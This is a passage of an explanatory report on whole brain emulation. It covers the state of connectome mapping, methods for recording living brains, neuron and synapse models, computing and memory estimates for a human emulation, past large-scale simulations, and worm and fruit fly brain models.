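But an antibody shows only the protein it was made for, so researchers have to choose their targets in advance. Mass spectrometry has found 500 to 850 peptides (short protein fragments, many of them signals between cells) in the mouse brain, so 20 proteins is a small start. To reduce the staining needed, LICONN's developers trained a neural network to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from structure alone, and it did so with high accuracy on images outside its training data.

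### What researchers have mapped so far

| Tissue | Year | Neurons | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, *C. elegans* | 1986 | 302 | Complete, pieced together by hand from several animals |
| Fruit fly larva | 2023 | 3,016 | Complete |
| Adult female fly, brain | 2024 | About 140,000 | Complete and proofread |
| Adult male fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,700 | Complete and proofread |
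| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | 2025 | About 120,000 | Roughly 1,700 axons proofread by January 2025 |
| Human, 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | 2024 | About 16,000 | 104 neurons proofread at release |

The map of the larval fruit fly's brain contains 548,000 synapses, as Dattaro reports in *How Larval Fruit Fly Brains Convert Sensory Signals to Movement*. No map of a whole vertebrate brain is complete yet. Several teams have imaged the entire brain of a larval zebrafish, and Januszewski and Jain describe a fully proofread map of it as upcoming.

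The largest complete map so far is of the male fly's central nervous system. Berg and colleagues published the final version in the journal *Cell* in September 2026. It contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the project. The map covers the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Because the neck between them is intact, researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs.

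Reports disagree about the number of synapses. Januszewski and Jain give 125 million, while *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, an announcement from the British research funder UKRI, gives 124 million. In their preprint, Berg and colleagues count 46 million sites that send signals, connected to 312 million sites that receive them. A sending site in a fly usually has several receivers. Both ends belong to a proofread neuron in only 40.1% of these connections, or about 125 million, which is probably where the lower figures come from.

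The map is "complete" in the sense that it includes practically every neuron, but many connections are still missing, mostly because they end on small twigs that nobody has attached to a cell. About 18% of the synapses detected by the software are wrong, and it misses about 19% of the real ones. Researchers have still run models on the fly maps.

For mammals, a cubic millimetre is a very small sample. In the mouse it is about 0.2% of the brain. The human sample measures 1.05 mm³, and a human brain is about 1.2 million mm³, so it is about 0.00009% of the whole, or less than a millionth. (Zanichelli and colleagues print two figures for this, 0.00007% and 0.000001%. The first is roughly right, and the second is too small by a factor of almost 90.)

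### What a mouse or a human map would cost

Adjusted for inflation, the worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent zebrafish work costs about $100. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. In their survey, Zanichelli and colleagues project that the cost will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030. A human map would then cost about $86 billion, if a trend drawn mostly from small animals holds for mammals.

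Estimates of the cost and time needed to map a mouse brain vary widely. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for Asimov Press, Schons cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, which estimated $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, and the whole project could take 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same report for a proofreading cost of "upwards of $1 billion", so the older figure is itself uncertain. Schons now thinks a mouse map is possible in about five years for $100 million.

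His claim depends on expansion microscopy that enlarges tissue about 20 times, E11 Bio's barcodes and PATHFINDER. Wellcome's estimate for imaging alone exceeds his entire budget, so cheap light microscopes would have to replace the electron microscopes. Proofreading would also strain the budget. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, and proofreaders are paid $10 an hour, a 500 mm³ mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours and cost $74 million. The barcodes would have to reduce that cost considerably.

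All three techniques work, but they have been tested on small samples and mostly separately. E11 Bio's demonstration covered about 0.01 mm³, a fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain, and expanded the tissue only fivefold. PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain came from electron microscope images, not expanded tissue. The $100 million figure is therefore a reasonable target for an engineering programme, but not yet a reliable cost estimate.

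A map of a human brain would also produce a huge amount of data. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels. At two bytes per voxel, a brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take up 2.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), and the usual range of brain sizes gives 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the digital storage in the world in 2025. One compression method shrinks such images up to 128 times without making the neurons harder to trace, which would leave roughly 16 to 22 exabytes (thousandths of a zettabyte), an amount that a few large data centres could hold.

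Imaging a human brain would be harder than storing the images. At present speeds, it would take about 30,000 electron microscopes to finish within ten years.

### Recording a living brain

A wiring map doesn't show how a neuron responds to its inputs, or what the neuron does while the animal looks for food. To find out, researchers have to record living neurons. Functional MRI is too slow and too coarse for this. It measures blood oxygen, which takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, and even a high-resolution scan averages over tens of thousands of neurons at a time.

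Calcium imaging records the most individual neurons. Researchers give the cells a gene for a protein that glows when it binds calcium, and watch through a window in the skull. Calcium rushes into a neuron when it fires, so active cells light up. The glow lasts much longer than the spike, so spikes in quick succession blur together. It takes about 150 milliseconds to fade by half with one common version of the protein, and about 40 with a newer one.

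The microscope adds its own delay because it scans from point to point, so the more neurons it records, the less time it spends on each. In the largest recording, researchers followed about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex but took only two pictures a second, so a neuron firing ten times a second would fire five times between pictures.

Voltage imaging uses a protein or dye that responds directly to the cell's voltage, and it can pick out single spikes. But the protein or dye has to be in the cell's thin outer membrane, so there isn't much of it, and its brightness changes only slightly. The microscope must take hundreds of pictures a second, with very little light in each. Stronger illumination helps, but it damages the cells, which often limits a session to minutes. One team recorded a little over 300 spiking neurons in mouse cortex, 400 times a second, for more than 20 minutes. Other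 teams have recorded tens of thousands in the small, transparent brain of a zebrafish larva.

Electrodes measure the timing of neural activity most precisely. A Neuropixels probe, a silicon needle with hundreds of recording sites, times spikes to the millisecond at any depth it can reach. It detects only nearby neurons, and a set of probes in one animal typically records hundreds to a few thousand neurons. In human patients during surgery, single probes have recorded about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

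No method has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with every spike visible. Researchers have come closest with the zebrafish larva, at about 80% of the brain, and the worm, at about 50% of its neurons, but they took too few pictures a second to catch individual spikes. Recording a larger brain this completely is much further off. Sampling all 70 million neurons of a mouse 200 times a second, a modest rate for spikes, would take 14 billion measurements a second, compared with 2 million a second in the million-neuron recording.

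These methods also leave out most of the brain's chemistry. Researchers have reliable glowing sensors for only about 12 to 15 of the hundreds of neuromodulators and other signalling chemicals.

Even a perfect recording might not reveal how the neurons affect one another, because different circuits can produce the same activity. If two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. To tell these apart, researchers can make a chosen neuron fire and see how the others respond. In animals, they often do this with optogenetics, which adds light-sensitive channels to the cells. Nobody can currently do this for single neurons in a living human brain.

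### Why mapping can scale and recording cannot

Fixed brain tissue keeps for years, so a team can cut it up and image the pieces on different machines. Adding machines shortens the work almost in proportion. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that twenty 91-beam microscopes could image a mouse brain in about four years, so forty could do it in about two. Imaging a human brain, which is some 2,400 times larger, would require the same kind of work but a forbidding amount more of it.

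A spike lasts about a millisecond and can't be recorded later, so recording a whole brain means measuring every neuron at once, in place, without harming the animal. Light scatters in brain tissue, and the best microscopes can resolve individual cells only to a depth of about 1.3 millimetres, while a human brain is about 93 millimetres from top to bottom. More microscopes outside the skull wouldn't reach any deeper, stronger light would heat the tissue, and enough electrodes to record every neuron would destroy it.

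The most hopeful exception is "neural dust", tiny implants that would draw power from ultrasound and use it to send back recordings. Researchers have tested it in the nerves and muscles of rodents. Nobody has shown that it could work throughout a brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues think single-cell recordings of a whole human brain will probably be "permanently out of reach".

Anyone emulating a human brain would therefore have to work out how most of its neurons behave from the map alone, using rules learned from animals that researchers can both record and map. Very few datasets so far include both neural activity and wiring from the same animal. Researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex while the animal was alive, then mapped the same tissue. Google and its collaborators have also released a preliminary dataset that combines activity and wiring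 from the whole brain of one zebrafish larva.

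## How a brain map becomes a running model, and what computing it needs

A finished map lists which neurons connect and how many synapses join them. To run it as a model, researchers also need an equation for how each neuron responds to its inputs, and values for the equation's parameters. The computer then simulates the neurons' activity in small time steps, often a tenth of a millisecond long. At each step it updates every neuron's voltage, finds the neurons that have fired and passes their spikes along the connections in the map.

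### The simplest spiking neuron

Models built from connectomes usually start with the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. This is a point neuron, so it has one voltage, V, and no shape. The voltage follows the equation

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

Here V_rest is the neuron's resting voltage, I is the current flowing in, R is the resistance of the cell's membrane, and τ sets how quickly the voltage responds. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest, and the second term pushes the voltage up. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets V to its resting value.

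Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, a steady current makes RI equal to 20 millivolts, and the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest. A neuron that starts at rest then follows

V − V_rest = 20 (1 − e^(−t/20))

The voltage reaches the threshold of 15 millivolts when e^(−t/20) = 1/4, so the first spike comes after 20 ln 4 ≈ 28 milliseconds. The neuron then resets and starts again, firing about 36 times a second. With RI at 30 millivolts, the first spike would come after about 14 milliseconds. With RI at 15 millivolts or less, the neuron would never fire, because the leak would cancel the current before the voltage reached the threshold.

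In a network, the current comes mostly from other neurons. Each spike from neuron j changes neuron i's current by w, the strength of the connection, after a short delay. Simulating a neuron this way takes little computing, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 4 to 40 arithmetic operations for each millisecond of the neuron's activity. But a model neuron this simple can't fire in bursts, as many real neurons do.

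### Ion channels and branches

An integrate-and-fire neuron spikes because a programmer wrote a rule telling it to. In the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which dates from 1952 and experiments on the giant nerve fibre of the squid, the spike comes out of the physics of the membrane:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge. The three terms after I are currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g is the maximum conductance of that kind of channel, and each E is the voltage at which its current stops. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. When the voltage rises, the sodium gates open and let in positive charge, which raises the voltage further. A moment later the sodium channels shut, potassium flows out, and the voltage falls.

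A multi-compartment model divides the neuron into segments, each with its own voltage and channels, and lets current flow between neighbouring segments. The position of a synapse therefore affects the result, unlike in a point-neuron model. Two inputs that arrive together on the same branch may set off a local spike there, while the same two inputs on separate branches do not.

Some of these models have thousands of compartments, though Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five are thought to be enough in many situations. In their data, a five-compartment neuron takes about 3,450 operations per millisecond, at least 86 times as many as an integrate-and-fire neuron. The most detailed simulations, which model individual atoms, cover a few microseconds at best, even on special hardware, and are unrealistic for a single working neuron. Nobody knows how much detail a faithful emulation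 would need.

### What the map leaves out

More detailed equations need more numbers, and a connectome supplies few of them. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of those synapses or the electrical properties of the cells (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Modellers fill in these missing values in various ways.

| What is missing | Common shortcut | Better evidence |
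|---|---|---|
| Strength of a connection | Assume it is proportional to the number of synapses | The size of each synapse, or a fit to recordings |
| Whether it excites or inhibits | Predict the neurotransmitter from the cell's appearance | Stains for particular proteins |
| Delay | Use one value everywhere, or none | The length of the axon and the speed of its spikes |
| Ion channels and threshold | Give every neuron the same values | Electrical recordings from each type of cell |
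| Neuromodulators | Leave them out | Glowing sensors, for the few chemicals that have them |

The best-known model of a whole fly brain, by Shiu and colleagues (2024), relies heavily on the shortcuts. The team gave every neuron the same properties and found a single multiplier for all the connection strengths by trial and error.

The size of a synapse in a brain map may be a good clue to its strength. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which researchers recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex and then examined the same synapses with an electron microscope. Larger synapses were reliably stronger. If that holds across the brain, software could infer connection strengths from the images, but so far the result covers only one region in one species.

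To measure a cell's electrical properties directly, researchers press a fine glass pipette against it, a technique called patch clamping. They inject a known current and record the voltage, usually for minutes or hours per cell. Modellers then adjust the values in the equations until the model neuron behaves like the real one. They used to do this by hand, but now they often use genetic algorithms, which generate new sets of values from the best previous ones, or gradient descent, the method used to train language models.

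A model can reproduce a neuron's spikes and still have the wrong parameters. The neuron above, with RI equal to 20 millivolts, might have a resistance of 200 megohms and a current of 100 picoamps, or 100 megohms and 200 picoamps. Both versions fire every 28 milliseconds, so you can't tell them apart from their spikes alone. But if you inject another 50 picoamps, the first version fires after 14 milliseconds and the second after 18. This is why Zanichelli and colleagues want experiments that disturb neurons, as well as recordings of neurons left alone.

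Nobody can patch-clamp all 86 billion neurons in a human brain, so a human model would have to rely mostly on rules learned in small animals such as worms and fish. Nobody has tested whether those rules carry over to humans.

### Plasticity, from milliseconds to weeks

The model described so far has fixed connection strengths, but in a living brain they change over periods ranging from less than a second to weeks.

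The quickest changes in synaptic strength last from hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds. In the commonly used Tsodyks-Markram model, a synapse has a store of resources, and each spike uses up a fraction of what remains. If the fraction is a half, three spikes in quick succession have 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the greatest possible effect. The store then refills. Models of this kind fit recordings well.

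Changes that last for hours or days probably underlie most learning. A standard rule looks at the timing of spikes. If the sending neuron fires a time Δt before the receiving one, the connection strengthens by

Δw = A e^(−Δt/τ₊)

where A is the largest possible change and τ₊ is typically tens of milliseconds. If the order is reversed, the connection weakens. Simple versions of the rule fail when neurons fire in bursts. Rules that strengthen connections between neurons that fire together can also run away, because a stronger connection makes the two more likely to fire together again. Modellers have to add something to stop this.

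Over days to weeks, synapses form and disappear, so the wiring diagram itself changes. The timing rule leaves out both these changes and the factors they depend on: which genes are active, which proteins the cell makes, sleep, stress and hormones.

The slow changes are also the hardest to measure. Learning the rule for a synapse requires knowing its state before and after it changes, but the microscopes that show synapses in full detail destroy the tissue, so researchers see each synapse only once. They can compare tissue from trained and untrained animals, but a 20% increase in average synapse strength could mean that every synapse grew 20% stronger or that a fifth of them doubled in strength, and those outcomes imply different rules. Researchers can use a light microscope to image the same synapses near the surface of a living brain for weeks, but it doesn't show most of their molecules.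 They can also measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but in conditions quite unlike those in a brain.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo by a LessWrong writer who posts as djbinder, proposes a way around this. djbinder wrote the memo with help from an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, which did most of the work on the appendices, where most of the calculations discussed below appear. Laboratories would grow huge numbers of neurons, stimulate each in a known way, preserve it at a chosen moment and read out its molecular state. A million such measurements would cost roughly $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be needed.

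djbinder also argues that the slow rules must be more exact than the fast ones. Antidepressants, lost sleep and even a change of one amino acid in one enzyme affect mood, memory or thinking, whereas people who lose a good deal of brain tissue can still think and speak. I​t is an uneven comparison. One of the examples, benzodiazepines, are sedatives that impair memory by acting on fast inhibitory synapses, so the fast signalling seems to need care as well. Losing one patch of brain is also very different from having every synapse slightly wrong.

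### What a frozen model can do

A frozen model leaves out slow plasticity, so it can't learn, but it suits many experiments. Researchers can silence any group of neurons, see what changes, and restart from exactly the same state a thousand times, which they can't do with an animal. A frozen model may be all they need to test whether a map and a set of equations can reproduce a brain's immediate responses.

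Zanichelli and colleagues estimate computing needs for two human scenarios, both of which are frozen in this sense. The more detailed one includes the quick changes that fade within seconds, but the emulated brain can't form a lasting memory in either scenario.

djbinder guesses that a frozen emulation would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. There is a good reason to worry about longer runs. A living brain continually adjusts its synapses to keep activity within bounds, and a frozen model with slightly too much excitation has no way to correct itself. But a bad learning rule could be worse than none, since its errors would build up in the connections. Modellers may therefore have frozen emulations that work for a minute long before they have learning ones that work for a year.

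### From operations to chips

The more detailed scenario of Zanichelli and colleagues has five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and Tsodyks-Markram synapses. In real time, with 10,000 steps a second, the figures from their data are:

Neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million FLOP/s ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 FLOP/s ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The synapses account for 98% of the work, so the total is still about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. An H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can do 67 × 10¹² ordinary operations a second. At that rate, the emulation would need about 209,000 chips.

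Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic. They compare the requirement with Colossus, xAI's computing cluster, whose first 100,000 H100 chips could in theory do more than 10²⁰ operations a second. That peak relies on tensor cores, circuits that multiply large, dense blocks of numbers. Connections in a brain are sparse and irregular, so djbinder counts only the chip's general-purpose circuits. By that count, 100,000 H100s supply 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a little under half of what the model needs.

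The scenario's assumptions are the larger source of uncertainty. If each neuron needed 500 compartments instead of five, and computation rose in proportion, the total would be about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which would take about 650,000 chips. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail.

### Why memory and communication matter more

Estimating the number of chips from operation counts alone assumes that the chips never wait for data. At 16 bytes per synapse, reading every synapse 10,000 times a second means moving 27 exabytes a second (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second from its main memory, so the job would take about 9 million chips. Even if reusing data cut reads from main memory by nine-tenths, it would still take 900,000 chips, far more than the arithmetic requires.

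Almost all of this reading is unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex fire perhaps one to five times a second, so at nearly every step no spike arrives at a given synapse. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, calculating all of its recovery since the last spike at once. This takes about 100 operations per spike, instead of eight at every step. At one spike a second, the work per synapse falls from 80,000 operations a second to about 100.

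The whole model runs only about 44 times faster, because the neurons' voltages still need updating at every step. djbinder expects a speedup of 10 to 50 times in practice. The published tests behind that range used single chips, while a model of a human brain would run across tens of thousands.

Storage now becomes the main limit, because a synapse takes up memory even when it is idle. djbinder's headline estimate is 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, with 3 to 5 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). But an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 3 to 5 petabytes would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips. The appendix shows where the lower numbers come from:

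| Assumption | Memory | H100s at 80 GB each |
|---|---|---|
| No long-term plasticity, 16 bytes per synapse | 2.7 PB | 34,000 |
| Long-term plasticity added | 5 PB | 62,500 |
| The same, with many numbers stored at half precision | 3.5 PB | 43,750 |
| The same, with about 43% of synapses deleted | 2 PB | 25,000 |
| The same, with about 71% of synapses deleted | 1 PB | 12,500 |

djbinder rounds the last three rows to 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000. Half precision therefore closes part of the gap, and deleting the weakest synapses closes the rest. The memo acknowledges that nobody has validated such deletion in a detailed brain model. It is an awkward thing to assume in an emulation, since a person's weak synapses might hold something that the person would miss. Half precision may save less than the table suggests, too: if the variables for plasticity need full precision, the total is about 4.5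 petabytes, or 56,000 chips. Without deletion, roughly 44,000 to 62,500 is a fairer reading of the memo's own figures.

Communication could raise the number of chips needed again. Even after event-driven savings, the synapses would need 10 to 15 petabytes of scattered memory reads and writes per second, and chips may reach only 10% to 30% of their normal speed on this kind of access. In the worst case, that alone would occupy about 50,000 H100s. Spikes also have to travel between chips, and every chip must finish one time step before any can begin the next. To run in real time, each step, including this communication, must finish within a tenth of a millisecond.

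Newer machines help less with these problems than their headline speeds suggest. Every two years, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has grown by a factor of 3, memory speed by 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by 1.4. El Capitan, an American supercomputer completed in 2024, has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

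### A much smaller estimate of the brain's computing power

In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. That is 14,000 times less than the figure for the detailed emulation, and would take about 15 H100s by the same count.

The two numbers measure different things. Carlsmith estimated how much computing it would take to match what the brain gets done, given the right program. An emulation also has to reproduce how the brain does it, which can take more computing. For example, a phone can add two numbers with one instruction, but reproducing how a 1970s pocket calculator added them means computing the states of thousands of transistors.

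One of Carlsmith's methods multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes a second and by 1 to 100 operations per spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The emulation estimate is higher partly because it computes every synapse at all 10,000 steps. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive lowers it to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, nearly all of which goes to simulating the neurons' channels and branches. If those details turn out not to affect what the brain can do, the two estimates move close together.

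Carlsmith's estimate is no help in finding the right program. An emulation project uses thousands of times more computing partly to avoid having to find it.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

For years, public forecasts about brain simulation were mostly about computers. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, launched the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build detailed brain models on IBM supercomputers. In 2009 he told a TED audience that a human brain could be built within ten years.

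In 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project, with Markram as its leading figure, as a ten-year flagship research project with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Its best-known goal was to simulate the whole human brain. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management. The project changed its leadership and shifted its focus to shared data, software and hardware for neuroscience. It ended in 2023 without a working human brain model.

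Blue Brain's main published result, in 2015, was a model of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. Each simulated neuron had many compartments and realistic ion channels. No connectome of the tissue existed, so the team estimated the connections from the shapes of sample cells and where their branches would meet.

The failed forecast is weak evidence that emulation is impossible. Computing power grew roughly as fast as the planners needed, but the collection of brain measurements for the model fell behind. Some of the project's tools remained available after it ended, including NEST, a program for running very large networks of point neurons.

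### The largest runs so far

Researchers had simulated as many neurons as the human brain contains well before the Human Brain Project began. In 2005 the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich ran one second of a network with 100 billion neurons. His computers couldn't store its almost one quadrillion connections, so the program regenerated them whenever it needed them. In 2012 an IBM team ran 530 billion very simple neurons, about six times the human number, and stressed that the network was not a biologically realistic brain.

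*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024), a study led from Fudan University in Shanghai, is the most ambitious attempt to tie such a network to a real person. In 2025, a Japanese and American team instead simulated far fewer but much more detailed neurons on Fugaku, Japan's largest supercomputer.

| Run | Neurons | Neuron model | Source of the wiring | Time to compute one second | What the team checked |
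|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | Point | General anatomy of mammals | 50 days | Brain-like rhythms |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | Simplified point | Long-distance links in the macaque | About 26 minutes | Speed and scale |
| Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | Leaky integrate-and-fire | Scans of one man's brain | 65 to 119 seconds | Match to his fMRI signals |
| Fugaku, 2025 | About 9 million, mouse cortex | Multi-compartment | Averages from the Allen Institute's databases | About 32 seconds | Mainly speed and scale |

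Lu and colleagues scanned one author's brain and divided it into 23,863 small blocks. They gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter. Diffusion MRI, which follows the movement of water along bundles of fibres, supplied the probability of a connection between any two blocks, and the program chose connections at random according to those probabilities. Diffusion MRI can't show which way a fibre carries its signals.

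The full network had 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. The stated averages, 100 inputs per neuron in the cerebellum and 1,000 per neuron elsewhere, give only 23.9 trillion. The total is exactly double that, presumably because each connection uses two types of receptor. Each chip had 16 gigabytes of memory, which leaves less than 5 bytes per synapse, compared with 16 or more in djbinder's estimates. One second of activity took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. The often-repeated figure of "1/120 of real time" comes from the slowest case. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper on the same platform, no present technology could run a nearly complete human brain with realistic structure faster than real time.

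The team adjusted the model's connection strengths until its simulated blood-oxygen signals followed the man's own fMRI recording. The two correlated at 0.93 while he was resting. This high correlation mostly measures how well the fitting worked, because the team had fitted the model to those same signals.

The team also tried a task in which the man looked at pictures and rated how pleasant each one was, over 30 trials. They used his fMRI signals, not the pictures themselves, to work out what input his visual cortex must have had. They fed that input into the matching part of the network and let the activity spread. Across the whole brain, the model's signals correlated with his at 0.53 on average. A separate statistical formula, not the network itself, then turned the model's activity into predicted ratings, which correlated with his real ones at 0.575. With only 30 trials, the true figure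 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.78. These results are some evidence that the large-scale wiring carries signals to roughly the right places.

A still larger and faster machine may soon run a model of similar size. Researchers at Jülich in Germany plan to use JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer (capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second), to simulate a network of about 20 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the size of the human cortex. Around the start of 2026, they had tested how their software scales but had not reported the full run. The plan looks feasible because JUPITER has about 24,000 graphics chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each, or about 23 bytes per synapse. The model's wiring will have to come from averages too, because no human connectome exists.

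### Why the neuron count was not enough

None of these networks can follow an instruction or remember a face, mainly because their wiring is statistical. What a person knows depends largely on which particular neurons connect and how strongly, and a program that draws connections at random, even with the right probabilities, loses that information. Shuffling the parameters within each layer of a language model would have the same effect. The number, average and spread of the parameters would stay the same, but the model would produce gibberish.

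Fitting a model to brain scans can't restore the missing information. In the network of Lu and colleagues, a block of cortex contains about 830,000 neurons on average, and each fMRI scan gives one number for all of them. At one scan every 0.8 seconds, an hour of recording produces about 107 million numbers, but the network has 47.8 trillion synapses. A huge number of different networks would fit that recording equally well, and nearly all of them would contain none of the man's knowledge.

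An infant's brain also starts with little knowledge, but it learns, which the network of Lu and colleagues can't do because its connection strengths don't change with experience. Their network also has no delays between neurons, at most about a tenth as many synapses per neuron as some real neurons have, and no body or surroundings to learn from. Lu and colleagues list several of these gaps. The Fugaku model simulates neurons much better, but it doesn't learn either, and it isn't based on the connectome of an actual mouse.

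More computing would make all of these runs faster, but it would not supply the missing connections. To learn how much the real wiring matters, researchers have to work with animals small enough to have a complete brain map.

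## What the worm and fruit fly models have shown

The worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly have some of the most complete brain maps of any animals, and researchers have built many simulations from these maps. Some of them reproduce real behaviour. But in several of the best known, separately trained software produces much of the behaviour, and a video of the simulated animal walking doesn't show how much the brain's wiring contributed.

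### The worm after forty years

The worm's 302 neurons are few enough to simulate on a laptop, and each has a name and sits in nearly the same place in every worm. But four decades after the worm's wiring diagram was published in 1986, no one has built a faithful emulation of the animal.

OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm. Its volunteers wrote a program for modelling the nervous system at several levels of detail, and a physical simulation that treats the worm's body and the surrounding fluid as thousands of interacting particles. The virtual worm swims convincingly, but in the project's early films the programmers supplied the wave of muscle contraction that made it swim, and the simulated neurons played no part. In 2014 a member of the project used the worm's neural connections to steer a Lego robot, which moved around and backed away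 from walls, and news outlets described this as uploading a worm's mind.

BAAIWorm, which a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2024, joins a much more detailed nervous system to a body. Each of its 136 neurons has several compartments and realistic ion channels. The team adjusted the connection strengths until the activity of pairs of model neurons was about as correlated as in living worms. A trained readout converts motor neuron activity into contractions of 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards food, as real worms do. This is one of a worm's many behaviours, and 136 neurons is well short of the 90% that Zanichelli and colleagues require of a whole-brain model.

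The main obstacle is a shortage of measurements. Most worm neurons signal with voltages that rise and fall smoothly rather than with ordinary spikes, so modellers need to know how each cell responds to a range of inputs. The cells are tiny, and researchers have made good electrical recordings from only a small share of them. Worm neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. In 2023 a Princeton group stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, across more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The wiring diagram alone predicted these responses poorly.

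### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm, and a much cruder model of its brain has worked surprisingly well. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated 127,400 neurons from the map of the adult female's brain, about 91% of the 139,255 in the finished map. They modeled every cell as the same leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45.

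The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

w = (number of synapses) × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 mV

The sign depends on whether neuron j excites or inhibits, which the team took from software predictions of its neurotransmitter. They set the model's only free parameter, 0.275, so that a motor neuron called MN9 fires at roughly 80% of its maximum rate when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second. MN9 lifts the base of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The team took everything else from the map or from earlier studies of flies. With these values, a resting neuron would fire only if about 160 excitatory synapses delivered a spike at the same moment.

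In each experiment, the team made a chosen set of sensory neurons fire and let the activity spread for one simulated second, which took about five minutes on a single processor thread. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the head, 45 neurons responded to the weakest stimulus and 455 to the strongest. They then stimulated each of the 200 most active neurons individually to see which could make MN9 fire, and silenced each to see which ones MN9's firing depended on.

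Earlier work on living flies had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make the fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten correctly responded to sugar, and eight of them drove MN9. Living flies need five of the ten to feed, and silencing three of those five in the model reduced MN9's firing by more than a fifth.

The model also made untested predictions. Biologists had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9, though not when the sugar signal was strong. When the team used light to activate the neurons in living flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water but still extended it to strong sugar water, as the model had predicted.

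Another prediction concerned grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to the same neuron in the grooming circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the first group strongly activated that neuron, although the synapse counts alone suggest that both would. This is apparently because the second group also excites cells that inhibit that neuron. Recordings from living flies showed the same difference. This is better evidence for the model than the feeding results, because the team had set the free parameter using the feeding circuit and didn't adjust it for grooming.

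These results depend on the wiring. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths, keeping the same distribution, the sugar neurons activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 runs, compared with all 100 for the real map. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since random wiring is unlikely to contain a strong route from a few taste neurons to one motor neuron. But the team did not train the model, so the route could only have come from the wiring.

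The results also changed little when the free parameter was varied. Making it 30% larger or smaller reduced the share of correct predictions from 91% to 88% or 85%. The model was more sensitive to the assumption that the neurotransmitter glutamate always inhibits neurons, when in flies it can also excite them. When the team made glutamate excitatory in the model, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding.

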